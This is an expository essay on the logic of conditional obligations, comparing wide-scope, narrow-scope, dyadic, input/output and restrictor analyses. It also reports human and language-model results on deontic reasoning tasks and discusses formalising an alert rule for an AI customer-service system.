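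Many logicians concluded that neither O(A→B) nor A→OB was adequate and introduced the two-place operator O(B/A). But even sophisticated systems of this kind can have odd consequences. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) examines a system that José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed in 2022. Suppose a student's exam grade ought to be A if it is A or B, and ought to be C if it is C or D. In their system, it follows that if he can't get an A, he ought to get a C, even though he could still get a B. Kjos-Hanssen quotes a reviewer, Jaap Hage, who doubted that one logic could easily cover both what is ideal and what people should do in the actual world. Chisholm's puzzle makes that doubt reasonable, since "he ought to tell them" and "he ought not to tell them" seem to answer these two questions.

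### Gentle murder

James Forrester (1984) found a case in which factual detachment seems to make a wrongful act obligatory. If you murder Auntie, you ought to murder her gently. You are going to murder her, so by factual detachment you ought to murder her gently. You can't murder her gently without murdering her, and whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory, so you ought to murder her. As Shackel notes, one can answer that the conditional is true only with wide scope, which blocks the detachment. But the wide-scope formula is true merely because murder is forbidden, and "it ought to be that if you murder her, you murder her brutally" is true for the same reason. A stronger "if" with narrow scope doesn't help, because it still allows factual detachment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is hard to believe a person could acquire a duty to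 kill his mother gently just because he is going to kill her, when he could avoid killing her.

#### How this differs from the misreading

Forrester's conclusion has the form OA, like the conclusion of the misreading, but his argument goes wrong in the step from the fact that you will murder her to a duty to do it gently. Let A be "you murder her" and B "you murder her gently". B entails A, so O(B→A) is a theorem, and the later step from OB to OA is valid in standard deontic logic. In the promise example, the step from OB to OA is invalid because meeting her doesn't entail having promised.

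Forrester's argument also requires the premise that you are going to murder Auntie, but the misreading's inference from O(A→B) to OA does not. Since it ought to be that if you murder her, you murder her gently, that inference would imply that even people who would never hurt anyone have a duty to murder her. Restricting factual detachment would therefore block Forrester's argument but not the misreading.

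In the promise example, confusing wide with narrow scope is a milder mistake than reading O(A→B) as "ought A because B". Someone who reads it as A→OB will think that if he has promised to meet her, he ought to meet her, which is usually correct. Someone who reads it as "ought A because B" will think that he ought to promise to meet her.

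## Obligation given a condition: the two-place operator

O(A→B) can't express the difference between a thief who returns the goods and one who keeps them, because its semantics only divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal. The semantics for the two-place formula O(B/A), "B is obligatory given A", ranks worlds, so we can ask which worlds are best among those where something has already gone wrong.

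### The best worlds where A holds

O(B/A) is true when B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, traces this definition to Sven Danielsson (1968) and Bengt Hansson (1969). The unconditional OB is the special case where the condition is a logical truth and so excludes no worlds. The ideal worlds of the earlier sections are now the top-ranked worlds.

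Lewis (2000), in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy*, illustrates the idea with a robbery. It ought not to be that you are robbed, so it also ought not to be that you are robbed and then helped. But given that you have been robbed, you ought to be helped. The robbery rules out the best worlds, and in the best of the remaining ones somebody helps you.

For promises, take again the clinic that forbids its doctors from promising to see a patient on a particular day. Let A be "the doctor promises to come on Monday" and B "she comes on Monday". Suppose there are three worlds:

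| Rank | World | A | B | A→B | A→¬B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | no promise, no visit | false | false | true | true |
| second | promise kept | true | true | true | false |
| worst | promise broken | true | false | false | true |

The truth values of the formulas follow from this ranking:

| Formula | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| O(B/A) | true | The best world with a promise is the second, and she comes in it. |
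| OA | false | She makes no promise in the best world overall. |
| O(A→¬B) | true | A is false in the best world overall. |
| O(¬B/A) | false | She comes in the best world with a promise. |

This is how the two-place operator escapes Prior's paradox. Promising is forbidden in this example, so O(A→B) and O(A→¬B) are both true, and a doctor who has promised can't learn from them what to do on Monday. But O(B/A) is true and O(¬B/A) is false. The two-place counterpart of Prior's other entailment, from OB to O(B/A), also fails here, because O(¬B/A) is false even though the doctor doesn't come in the best world and O¬B is therefore true. As Loewer and Belzer point out, O(B/A) doesn't follow from ¬A either, so not standing on your head no longer creates any conditional duties.

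The definition gives trivial results when there is no best world. Suppose that giving more to charity is always better, without limit. Then no world where you give is the best one, and O(B/you give) is vacuously true for every B. Lewis and van Fraassen (1972, *The Logic of Conditional Obligation*) use a different condition, on which O(B/A) is true if some world with A and B ranks above every world with A but without B. On this condition, if you give, you ought to give more than £100, more than £1,000, and so on for every sum. Lewis notes that in such cases no possible world contains everything that ought to be the case.

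Two worlds can also be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other, for example if you have made two promises of equal weight and can keep only one. Parent distinguishes two meanings of "best" that give different results here. If a best world must be at least as good as every other, there is none, and everything is vacuously obligatory. If it is enough that no other world is better, both worlds are best, and you ought to keep one of the promises but needn't keep either one in particular. The second meaning gives the more sensible result. The examples below have finitely many worlds, all comparable, so all these definitions give the same results for them.

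### From O(B/A) to O(A→B) and back

O(B/A) entails O(A→B). Take any world that is best overall. If A is false in it, A→B is true. If A is true in it, it is also among the best worlds where A holds, because no world is better. O(B/A) then implies that B is true in it, so A→B is true as well. A→B therefore holds in every world that is best overall. This entailment is an instance of an axiom that Parent and Benzmüller (2024) call Sh in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*.

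The converse fails in the clinic, where O(A→¬B) is true and O(¬B/A) is false, but only because promising is forbidden there. If A is permitted, it holds in at least one ideal world, so the best worlds where A holds are themselves ideal. If O(A→B) is also true, B holds in all of them, and so O(B/A) is true.

When A is permitted, O(A→B) and O(B/A) are equivalent. If you are free to promise or not, the world where you make and keep a promise is as good as the one where you make none. O(A→B) and O(B/A) are then both true, and O(A→¬B) and O(¬B/A) are both false. The formulas differ only when A is forbidden, as with theft or late tax returns, which is why O(A→B) seems right for promises but fails for contrary-to-duty obligations.

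### Duties that lapse

O(A→B) entails O((A∧C)→B) for any C, which earlier gave the unwelcome duty to call your parents even though the call would set off a bomb. O(B/A) doesn't entail O(B/A∧C). You ought to call given that you promised to, because in the best worlds where you promised, there is no bomb and you call. You ought not to call given that you promised and there is a bomb, because in the best worlds where both are true, you don't call.

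Van Fraassen discusses a similar example by Lawrence Powers. John Doe and Suzy Mae have violated a duty, so he ought to marry her. But he has also shot her, so he can't. Von Wright's early axioms for a two-place operator, together with the principle that whatever follows from an obligation is obligatory, imply that he still ought to marry her. Van Fraassen keeps the principle and rejects the axioms. He thinks nearly all conditional duties have an unstated qualification, "everything else being equal". For example, you should answer questions truthfully, but not if the answer would help someone commit a crime.

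However, adding a condition doesn't always cancel a duty. If the ranking is transitive and has no gaps, O(B/A) entails O(B/A∧C) whenever C is permitted given A. If you ought to meet her given that you promised, you also ought to meet her given that you promised and are wearing a red coat.

If an obligation holds given a condition, it still holds when we add anything permitted given that condition. This is usually what we want, but it causes trouble for innocent exceptions. Suppose you promise to meet someone and she releases you from the promise. The release is permitted given the promise, so if you ought to meet her given that you promised, you still ought to meet her given that you promised and she released you. To avoid this, we have to rank worlds with a release below the others or give up the original duty. But the ranking only represents how good worlds are, and releases are unusual,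 not bad. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2024), in *Dyadic Obligations*, accept that a better treatment of exceptions would need a second ranking, of how normal worlds are.

### Chisholm's sentences with a ranking

The two-place operator also makes Chisholm's four sentences consistent. G is "he goes to help his neighbours" and T is "he tells them he is coming". Parent gives a model with four worlds:

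| Rank | Worlds |
|---|---|
| best | he goes and tells them |
| middle | he goes without telling them; he neither goes nor tells them |
| worst | he tells them but doesn't go |

In the best world he goes, so OG is true. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, so O(T/G) is true. In the best world where he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them, so O(¬T/¬G) is true. If he doesn't go in the actual world, all four sentences are true. None of them follows from the others, because O(B/A) avoids the entailments that made one of them redundant.

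OT is true in this model because he tells them in the best world. The solution works only because two inferences fail. The first goes from ¬G and O(¬T/¬G) to O¬T, which contradicts OT. The second assumes that adding conditions never cancels a duty, and goes from OT to O(T/¬G), which contradicts O(¬T/¬G).

### The cost: no factual detachment

The fact that A, together with O(B/A), therefore doesn't give OB. If the doctor at the clinic has promised to come on Monday, O(B/A) is true, but so is O¬B, because in the best world overall she makes no promise and doesn't come. Here that is awkward, because a patient who asks what the doctor ought to do on Monday wants an answer that takes the promise into account.

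In *Why be Afraid of Identity?*, Parent agrees with the logician van Eck that a conditional duty is hard to take seriously if it never leads to an unconditional one, since nobody could then act on it. There are three main replies.

Van Fraassen compares O(B/A) with conditional probability. If rain has a probability of 90% given dark clouds, and the clouds are dark, you still can't conclude that rain has a probability of 90%, because you may also know that the wind is about to blow the clouds away. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that you should apply the conditional probability only when the condition sums up all your evidence. Van Fraassen proposes a similar rule for applying the logic to duties, though the rule is not a theorem of the logic. If A sums up everything you know will be the case whatever you do, and O(B/A) is true, you should try to bring about B.

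A related reply uses the restricted factual detachment mentioned earlier, which applies only when A is settled. The best worlds where A holds are then the best worlds that remain possible.

Others change the definition of the unconditional O. Parent rejects two proposals of this kind. The first makes B obligatory if it is obligatory given a complete description of the actual world. But only one world fits that description, so everything true is obligatory and nothing else is. The second, by Lennart Åqvist, makes B obligatory if it is obligatory given at least one truth. This makes factual detachment valid but creates conflicts in the example of the dog and the warning sign. Given that the landlord forbids dogs, the best worlds have no dog and no sign, so there ought to be no sign. Given that he forbids dogs and there is one, there ought to be a sign.

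Van Fraassen's reply seems the best of the three. It explains why we normally infer a duty from a promise, and why we stop inferring it when we learn about the bomb. But it covers only facts that hold whatever you do. Chisholm's man could still go, so the rule doesn't require him to treat his staying at home as given. He can still use O(¬T/¬G) as conditional advice, and that may be all he needs.

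### The law O(A/A)

A holds in all the best worlds where A holds, so O(A/A) is true for every possible A, and on Hansson's definition for impossible ones too. The usual reading of this law is "if A is the case, A is obligatory", which seems absurd. Zvolenszky, in *Deontic Discourse*, imagines a wine etiquette that forbids drinking wine with artichokes, so that "if you eat artichokes, you must not drink wine" is true. "If you eat artichokes, you must eat artichokes" is false, since the etiquette doesn't require anyone to eat them, but the two-place semantics makes it a logical truth.

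Some logicians tried to block the law by requiring the condition to come earlier than what is obligatory. But in many conditional duties, both concern the same time. In Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot's example, there must be no fence, and if there is a fence, it must be white.

Prakken and Sergot argue that the law O(A/A) is harmless, and Parent defends them. Combined with factual detachment, it would let us infer OA from A, so every crime that happens would be obligatory. Without factual detachment, we can infer OA only when A is settled. They think this is no worse than the obligation that it either rains or doesn't rain, which also concerns something nobody can change.

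José Carmo and Andrew Jones object that once it is settled that there is a dog, the law makes the dog obligatory, so the duty not to have one disappears. They also think a genuine obligation must be one we can violate. Parent replies that "you ought to" suggests but does not imply that you could do otherwise, much as "some of them came" suggests that not all of them did. This explains why it sounds odd to call something unalterable obligatory, even if it is true.

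Zvolenszky isn't satisfied with such defences, because the sentence about artichokes is plainly false and an analysis of "must" should make it false. She argues that the problem arises in any theory that evaluates the duty in worlds where the condition holds and also explains duties by what happens in the best worlds. She proposes treating facts about what is required as basic instead of deriving them from a ranking.

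Parent shows that the law O(A/A) causes few problems within the logic, but O(A/A) may still be a poor translation of "if A, you must A", as the artichoke example suggests. One could also require that B be false in at least one world where A holds, so that nothing is obligatory merely because the condition guarantees it. This would make "given that you eat artichokes, you ought to eat artichokes" false, but it would also make "given that you eat artichokes, you ought to eat artichokes or drink water" false. "Given that you eat artichokes, you ought not to drink wine" could still be true.

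#### Adding the misreading

The misreading does much more damage in a logic with this law than O(A/A) does by itself. Suppose that we could infer from O(B/A) that the condition A ought to be the case. Then everything would be obligatory:

1. O(A/A) (law)
2. OA (from 1 by the bare inference)

Replacing A with ¬A in the same steps gives O¬A, which contradicts OA by principle D. The corresponding proof for O(A→B) needed a logical truth as an intermediate step, but here the premise comes directly from the law.

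The backward inference, which also requires OB, leads to the same result. If ⊤ is again any logical truth, O(⊤/A) and O⊤ are both true, so OA would follow. The "because" reading also fails, since it would turn O(A/A) into "A ought to be done because A".

### Rules without truth values

Some logicians think it is a mistake to give conditional duties truth values. "If you promise to meet her, meet her" is an instruction, not a description, so it seems neither true nor false. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed input/output logic on this basis in 2000. They write a rule as a pair (A, B), where A is the input and B the output, and ask what a set of rules requires in a given situation.

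In the simplest version, we start with the facts and everything that follows from them, and apply each rule whose input is among these statements. The output consists of the results and whatever follows from them. With the single rule (you promise, you meet her), the output includes "you meet her" if you promised, and contains only logical truths if you didn't.

This gives us a form of factual detachment. It also keeps facts and duties separate, because the input doesn't automatically become part of the output. For example, putting "you promise" in the input doesn't put it in the output, so there is no counterpart of O(A/A) unless we add one. The misreading would require applying the rule backwards, which no step in the procedure does.

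In Chisholm's example, the rules are that the man goes, that he tells his neighbours if he goes, and that he doesn't tell them if he doesn't go. If he doesn't go, the output is that he goes and doesn't tell them, which contradicts the facts. Makinson and van der Torre therefore proposed adding the restriction that we use only the largest sets of rules whose output is consistent with the facts. We then drop the rule that he goes, and the output is that he doesn't tell them. This is good advice for someone who stays at home, but it omits his duty to go, which he is breaking.

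The basic system also has the bomb problem. A rule still applies when we add facts to its input, so you would have to call your parents. To prevent this, we need exceptions to the rules or priorities among them.

### "If" as a restriction on "ought"

A ranking of worlds runs into trouble when we don't know which world we are in. In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss ten miners trapped together in either the east or the west shaft, but we don't know which. Flood water is coming, and we have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If we block the right one, all ten survive, and if we block the wrong one, all ten drown. If we block neither, one drowns. The last column of the table assumes that both locations are equally likely.

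| Action | Saved if in the east | Saved if in the west | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the east shaft | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block the west shaft | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

We ought to block neither shaft. If the probability that the miners are in the east shaft is p, blocking it saves 10p miners on average, which is more than the nine saved by blocking neither only if p is above 90%. But it also seems true that if they are in the east shaft, we ought to block it, and likewise for the west shaft. Since they are in one or the other, it seems to follow that we ought to block one of the shafts.

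Giving "ought" wide scope doesn't help. If we ought to block neither shaft, then we block neither in every ideal world. So "it ought to be that if the miners are in the east shaft, we block the east shaft" is true only if the miners aren't in the east shaft in any ideal world. Likewise, the matching conditional for the west shaft is true only if they aren't in the west shaft in any ideal world. But they must be in one of the two, so there are no ideal worlds.

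With a fixed ranking, the two-place operator has the same problem, because O(B/A) entails O(A→B). If we rank the six combinations of action and location by the number of miners saved, the best worlds are those where we block the shaft the miners are in, so we ought to block one of the shafts. If we instead rank the worlds where we block neither shaft highest, we block neither in the best world where the miners are in the east, so "given that they are in the east, we ought to block the east" is false.

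Van Fraassen notices part of this difficulty. He asks whether his definition makes gambling the most moral pursuit, since a gambler who wins a fortune could give it away. He answers that an outcome's value should reflect its likelihood. In the miners case, however, the condition changes the likelihoods, so the ranking has to change too.

Kolodny and MacFarlane therefore let the ideal worlds depend on the available information. Following the linguist Angelika Kratzer, they treat "if" as a restriction on "ought", not as a connective between two sentences. To evaluate "If they are in the east shaft, we ought to block the east shaft", we set aside all worlds where they are in the west and compare our options in the rest. There, blocking the east shaft saves ten, blocking neither saves nine, and blocking the west shaft saves none. So the conditional is true, and so is the matching one for the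 west shaft, although we ought to block neither shaft given what we actually know.

One could also make the two-place operator's ranking depend on information. They think this would still misrepresent English. It would treat "if … ought" as an idiom, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if so many languages built the same idiom from their words for "if" and "ought". The operator also can't handle mixed sentences such as "if John has promised to stop smoking, then either he ought to stop or he will be released from his promise". These are good objections to O(B/A) as an analysis of English, but not to using it in a formal system, where we choose our own notation.

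The restrictor account has the surprising consequence that modus ponens fails for English "if". The miners may be in the east shaft, and it is true that if they are, we ought to block it. But it isn't true that we ought to block it, because we don't know where they are. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that modus tollens would be just as bad. From the conditional and the fact that we ought not to block the east shaft, we could infer without looking that the miners aren't there.

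They also explain why modus ponens usually works. The inference is safe when we know the condition holds, because restricting our information to worlds where it holds changes nothing. If you know you promised to meet her, and that you ought to meet her if you promised, you can conclude that you ought to meet her. This explanation is close to van Fraassen's reply about total evidence.

### A conditional with three values

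Kolodny and MacFarlane choose the ideal worlds from those compatible with the information. If the information includes A, then A is true in all the ideal worlds, so "if A, then A ought to be the case" is again true. They suggest that such sentences are true but irrelevant to any decision. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger want to make them false in *Trivalent Semantics for Conditional Obligations*, a paper from the deontic logic conference DEON 2025.

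Their conditional has three values. "If you promise to meet her, you meet her" is true if you keep the promise, false if you break it, and void if you make no promise. They compare it to a bet that John will go to a party if Mary goes. If Mary stays at home, the bet is void.

This changes the meaning of O(A→B). With their conditional, the formula is true only if at least one ideal world contains a kept promise and none contains a broken one. If promising is forbidden, the formula is void instead of vacuously true. So "it ought to be that if you steal, you commit adultery" isn't true merely because stealing is forbidden. Prior's inference is still valid in their sense, because they count an inference as valid if it never leads from accepted sentences to a false one, and void sentences aren't false. O(A→B) still doesn't imply that you ought to promise, though it can now be true only if promising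 is permitted.

To deal with "if A, ought A", Égré and colleagues let "if" restrict the worlds we consider, but require only that at least one ideal world be among them, not all. "If I drink three beers a day, I ought to drink three beers a day" is then false when I drink less in some ideal world. But "if I drink three beers a day, I ought not to" can never be true, because I must drink the three beers in at least one ideal world. They defend this result on the grounds that nobody could satisfy such a duty under the supposition. That seems too strict, since people often say such things to drinkers, and the drinkers could stop.

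The account treats the miners case much as Kolodny and MacFarlane do, but it keeps modus ponens, mainly because it defines validity differently. For Égré and colleagues, an argument is valid if anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. If you accept that the miners are in the east shaft, you have set aside the worlds where they aren't, so you must accept that you ought to block the east shaft. Reasoning by cases fails because you can accept that the miners are in one of the two shafts without accepting that they are in either one in particular.

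Chisholm's four sentences can all be true together in this semantics, and none follows from the others, but nobody can accept all four at once. Once we accept that the man doesn't go, we no longer consider any world in which he goes, and the account implies that he no longer ought to go. The paper anticipates that some readers will find this hard to accept, and defends it by saying that going is no longer an option for him. That is plausible if he has missed the last train. But if we are certain he won't go only because we know he is lazy, it still seems right to say that he ought to.

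## How people and language models handle conditional duties

Psychologists have studied reasoning about conditional rules mostly through one puzzle, the selection task, which Peter Wason published in 1966. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the rule "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". Each of four cards represents a different occasion, with one side showing whether blood was spilled and the other whether the nurse wore gloves. You see only one side of each card and have to decide which cards you need to turn over to find out whether anyone broke the rule.

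| Visible side | Hidden side that would break the rule | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| blood | no gloves | yes |
| no blood | none | no |
| gloves | none | no |
| no gloves | blood | yes |

Many people choose "blood" and "gloves". Choosing "gloves" is a mistake because a nurse who wore gloves complied with the rule whether or not there was any blood.

People who choose "blood" and "gloves" may just be picking the cards that the rule mentions, or looking for a case where the nurse followed it. Their mistake resembles reading the rule backwards, as "if the nurse wears gloves, blood must have been spilled", which would make gloves without blood a violation. But someone who consistently read the rule backwards would turn over "gloves" and "no blood", and someone who read it as "if and only if" would need all four cards.

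The task also can't show whether people give "must" wide or narrow scope, because blood without gloves breaks the rule either way. It doesn't test for the misreading that blood ought to be spilled because the nurse will wear gloves, since someone could believe this and still choose the right cards when asked who broke the glove rule.

### Results with people

According to Abe and colleagues, fewer than 10% of people choose the correct pair of cards when the rule is abstract, such as "if a card has an odd number on one side, the other side has an uppercase letter". In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) combined 228 experiments and compared the four most commonly reported selections. In the table, A is the antecedent and B is the consequent.

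| Cards chosen | Abstract rules | Everyday rules | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| A and B | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| A, B and not-B | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| A and not-B (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

The 19% for abstract rules is higher than the usual figure partly because these percentages leave out everyone who made a selection other than the four. In one experiment, for example, 20 of 351 people chose the correct pair, which is 6% of all participants but 9% of those who made one of the four selections.

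People clearly do better with duties than with abstract rules, but the tasks differ in more than the word "must". People given an abstract rule have to find out whether it is true, while people given a duty usually take the rule for granted and look for someone who broke it.

Psychologists disagree about why duties are easier to reason about. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak (1985) proposed that people learn general schemas for permission and obligation from experience. One schema includes the principle that if you meet the condition for doing something, you *may* do it, which guards against thinking that you must. Ken Manktelow and David Over (1991) emphasised people's social roles and what each side stands to gain or lose. Leda Cosmides (1989) argued that evolution has given us specialised procedures for detecting cheats, who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Spilled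 blood is a hazard, not a benefit, and Cosmides and Tooby (2007) argued in *When Falsification Strikes* that a separate system handles precautions against hazards.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that duties are easier because they have a different logical form. On his view, a rule about duties really requires B, so people only have to look for cases of not-B. Beaman (2002) tested this by putting "it is a requirement that" in front of the whole conditional, which is close to an English version of O(A→B). The share of people who chose the not-B card rose from 25% to 40% for a rule about letters and numbers, and from 65% to 90% for a rule about under-age drinking. Cosmides and Tooby reply that the 15-point rise for letters and numbers is far too small to explain why people do so well with duties. The 25-point rise for the drinking rule isn't small, but they attribute it to the combined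 effect of the wording and the benefit.

Their own experiment is better evidence against Fodor. The rule was "it is required that if someone is under 18, that person drinks coke". When the not-B card showed someone drinking beer, 76% of participants chose it, but only 53% did when it showed someone drinking milk. Milk breaks this rule as much as beer does, so logical form can't explain the difference. People already know that laws about age and drinking concern alcohol, which could explain it without a mechanism for detecting cheats.

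Ragni and colleagues count at least 15 theories of the selection task and call this embarrassing for cognitive science. In the theory that fits their data best, people start from the antecedent and choose A, and some also read the conditional backwards and add B. Those who see that they should look for counterexamples choose A and not-B instead.

### Results with language models

Abe and colleagues gave nine language models 160 problems, half with duties and half with descriptive rules about things like numbers and letters. All nine are open-weight models, which anyone can download. An answer counted as correct only if it included both correct cards and no others. These are the results when the prompt contained no worked examples:

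| Model | Duties | Descriptive rules | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 70.0% | 30.0 |
| qwen3-32b | 98.8% | 60.0% | 38.8 |
| qwen3-14b | 97.5% | 52.5% | 45.0 |
| gemma3-27b | 77.5% | 38.8% | 38.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40.0% | 27.5 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 62.5% | 52.5% | 10.0 |
| gemma3-12b | 58.8% | 28.7% | 30.1 |
| olmo-2-32b | 36.2% | 21.2% | 15.0 |
| gemma3-4b | 17.5% | 12.5% | 5.0 |

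Every model did better with duties. The paper's text gives the largest gain as 41.2 points, but its results table has 45 for qwen3-14b. Three models made almost no mistakes with duties, and stronger models than these exist in late 2026, so the lower scores don't show how well today's best models would do.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of "must", because the descriptive rules pair things arbitrarily, while a rule about gloves and blood makes sense. People do somewhat better with everyday rules even when they involve no duty, and the study has no such rules for comparison. The sample prompt also asks which cards to turn over to "verify if the following rule holds true". If the problems about duties used the same wording, it is inaccurate, because the rule that nurses must wear gloves still holds when a nurse breaks it.

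The dataset leaves out permissions because no card could show one being broken. If the rule is that a visitor may enter when the lamp is on, no combination of lamp and visitor breaks it.

#### Matching or confirming?

A model that chooses "gloves" might be looking for cases that confirm the rule (confirmation bias) or choosing the cards whose words appear in the rule (matching bias). We can tell these apart by adding a "not" to the rule. If the nurse must *not* wear gloves when blood is spilled, "no gloves" is the confirming card, while "gloves" is still the matching card and is now also correct.

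The percentages below are gpt-oss-20b's results on 20 different duties of each form, with the glove rule used to represent all of them.

| Rule, if blood is spilled | Chose "gloves" | Chose "no gloves" |
|---|---|---|
| the nurse must wear gloves | 45% (wrong) | 55% (right) |
| the nurse must not wear gloves | 95% (right) | 5% (wrong) |

A model with confirmation bias would often choose "no gloves" in the second row, but this one hardly ever did. Olmo-2-32b and llama-3.3-70b show the same pattern more strongly. They chose the card that made the consequent true in 85% and 62.5% of cases respectively when the consequent had no "not", but in only 2.5% and 0% when it had one. Abe and colleagues conclude that matching bias explains the errors better than confirmation bias does.

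The same results count against a backward reading. Read backwards, the second rule becomes "if the nurse doesn't wear gloves, blood must have been spilled", so a model reading it this way would need to check the "no gloves" card. Unless the "not" prevents the backward reading, the models' mistakes seem to come from the words on the cards rather than from reversing the condition and the duty.

Matching bias doesn't explain everything. The four reasoning models (two gpt-oss and two qwen3) showed the opposite preference in their errors on descriptive rules, as the paper acknowledges. Gemma3-12b also went against matching bias on duties, wrongly choosing the card that made the antecedent false in 55% of cases when the rule didn't mention that card, but in only 10% when it did. Ragni and colleagues found that people's choices of different cards depend on one another, which counts against any version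 of matching in which people choose each card independently.

Whatever causes the mistake in gpt-oss-20b, two worked examples were enough to reduce it. After the model saw one example of a duty and one of a descriptive rule, its accuracy on duties rose to 91.2%, and it no longer chose the "gloves" card for any of the 20 plain rules. Asking models to reason step by step was less reliable. It raised llama-3.3-70b's score on duties from 62.5% to 83.8% but lowered gemma3-27b's from 77.5% to 62.5%.

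### From the duty back to its condition

To test the misreading directly, we would have to ask people what follows from a rule. For example, we could tell them that it ought to be that if blood is spilled, the nurse wears gloves, and that she ought to wear gloves. We would then ask whether it follows that blood ought to be spilled.

The closest evidence about people concerns conditionals without duties. *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning* (Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird, 2019) combined 39 experiments with 2,378 participants, leaving out those who failed to infer B from "if A, then B" and A. Of the rest, 42.3% made all four inferences tested, including A from B, a pattern that is correct only if "if" means "if and only if". Another 14.1% inferred A from B but didn't make all four inferences. So more than half affirmed the consequent. But the conditionals were abstract, and participants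 concluded that A *is* the case, not that it *ought* to be.

An experiment in *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought* does have "ought" in the conclusion. Participants read a short story and a conditional about the benefits or costs of an action. They then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly conclusions followed, such as that a man should get the members of a sect to eat more fruit and vegetables. This is reasoning from ends to means, which is different from the misreading.

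*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this misreading in language models. It reports tests of five models, including GPT-4o, on 480 arguments with two premises about duties, half of them valid. One of the invalid patterns is: if Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments; she must submit assignments; so she is a first-year student. This also affirms the consequent, which here is a duty. But it concludes only that Mia is a first-year student, whereas the misreading would imply that she ought to be one.

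According to the paper, the models did well on this pattern and worst on denying the antecedent, the inference that Mia needn't submit anything because she isn't a first-year student. But the detailed results give identical figures for the two patterns, so it is unclear how often the models made the backward inference. Across all patterns, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time without examples and 92% with them.

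The benchmark also has 640 problems with a single premise about duties. One pattern goes from "obligatory" to "permitted", which is valid by principle D. GPT-4o accepted it in only 57% of cases, although it always accepted the equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The wording is partly responsible. Some problems express permission as "you can choose to", and GPT-4o explained in one of them that having to look after your health doesn't leave you a choice. That seems a reasonable reading of the English, though the benchmark counts it as a mistake.

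Ozeki and colleagues compared problems about duties with parallel problems about what is certain or possible. Unlike in the selection task, the problems about duties weren't always easier. When given no examples, GPT-4o did better on duties if there were two premises (78% against 63%), but worse if there was one (84% against 94%).

On the single-premise problems about duties, GPT-4o also scored higher when the content agreed with common sense (94%) than when it didn't (72%). A future test of the misreading would therefore be better if it used a rule about made-up activities. Almost everyone would reject the conclusion that blood ought to be spilled, but they might do so because it is horrible rather than because it doesn't follow.

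Models may also respond to the word "must" regardless of what it applies to. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) tested whether models classify everyday sentences as deontic, meaning about duties. GPT-4o classified 2% of them as deontic, but 98% when they contained an expression like "must" or "ought to". The higher figure isn't clearly an error, since "you must take an umbrella" does use the language of duty. But people and GPT-4o differed when rating the strength of the obligation from 0 to 5. Adding these expressions raised people's average rating from 1.9 to 3.3 and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9. The study didn't test whether models can distinguish a duty to do A from a duty that depends on A.

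### Rules from real documents

Laws and company policies contain many conditional duties, often with definitions and exceptions. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks about US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Language models could answer directly or translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and let the program compute the answer.

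The best results on the hardest tasks varied widely by area. OpenAI's o3 got 44.4% of the tax calculations right, give or take about 16 points because there were only 35 calculations. On baggage fees, the same model reached 90.8% when it wrote programs and had worked examples to follow, but only 37.8% when it answered directly. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, the best score was 46.8 out of 100 on a measure that gives "yes" and "no" equal weight (the paper's abstract gives 46.6). Guessing would score about 50 if the two answers were equally common, though Dou and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions.

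These scores are weak evidence of how models interpret a single "if". To work out a baggage fee, a model has to find the right rules, apply them in the right order and add up the charges. It can interpret each conditional correctly and still get the total wrong because it overlooked an exception.

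## Writing conditional duties into formal systems for AI

Suppose a customer-service system has the rule "if a user reports an injury, the system must alert a human". Let A be "a user reports an injury" and B be "the system alerts a human within ten minutes". The time limit makes it clear when the system has missed an alert. An engineer could write the rule as O(A→B), A→OB or O(B/A). A fourth option is a triggered rule (A, B), which has a program output the duty B whenever A is among its facts.

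| | O(A→B) | A→OB | O(B/A) | Triggered rule (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a report, is there a duty to alert? | only if we hold the report fixed | yes | only if we hold the report fixed | yes |
| Without a report, are there absurd duties? | no outright ones, but absurd conditionals can be true | no outright ones, but absurd conditionals are true | no | no |
| Are reports obligatory? | no | no | no | no |
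| After a missed alert | violation; follow-up duties of the same form are trivial | violation; OB stays in force beside any follow-up duty | violation; a second formula can give a follow-up duty | violation; a second rule can give a follow-up duty |

The absurd conditionals are instances of Prior's paradoxes. The wide-scope version, "it ought to be that if a user reports an injury, the system deletes the report", is true if no ideal world contains an injury report. The narrow-scope version, "if a user reports an injury, the system ought to delete the report", is true whenever nobody has reported an injury.

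Both formulas give stranger results if the line to the human is down and nobody can repair it in time. If we hold this fixed, B is false in every remaining world. O(A→B) then implies that users ought not to report injuries. A→OB implies that no user has reported one, because on this semantics the system has no duty to do the impossible. An engineer can avoid both conclusions by dropping the rule while the line is down, but the program then needs some way to detect when to drop it.

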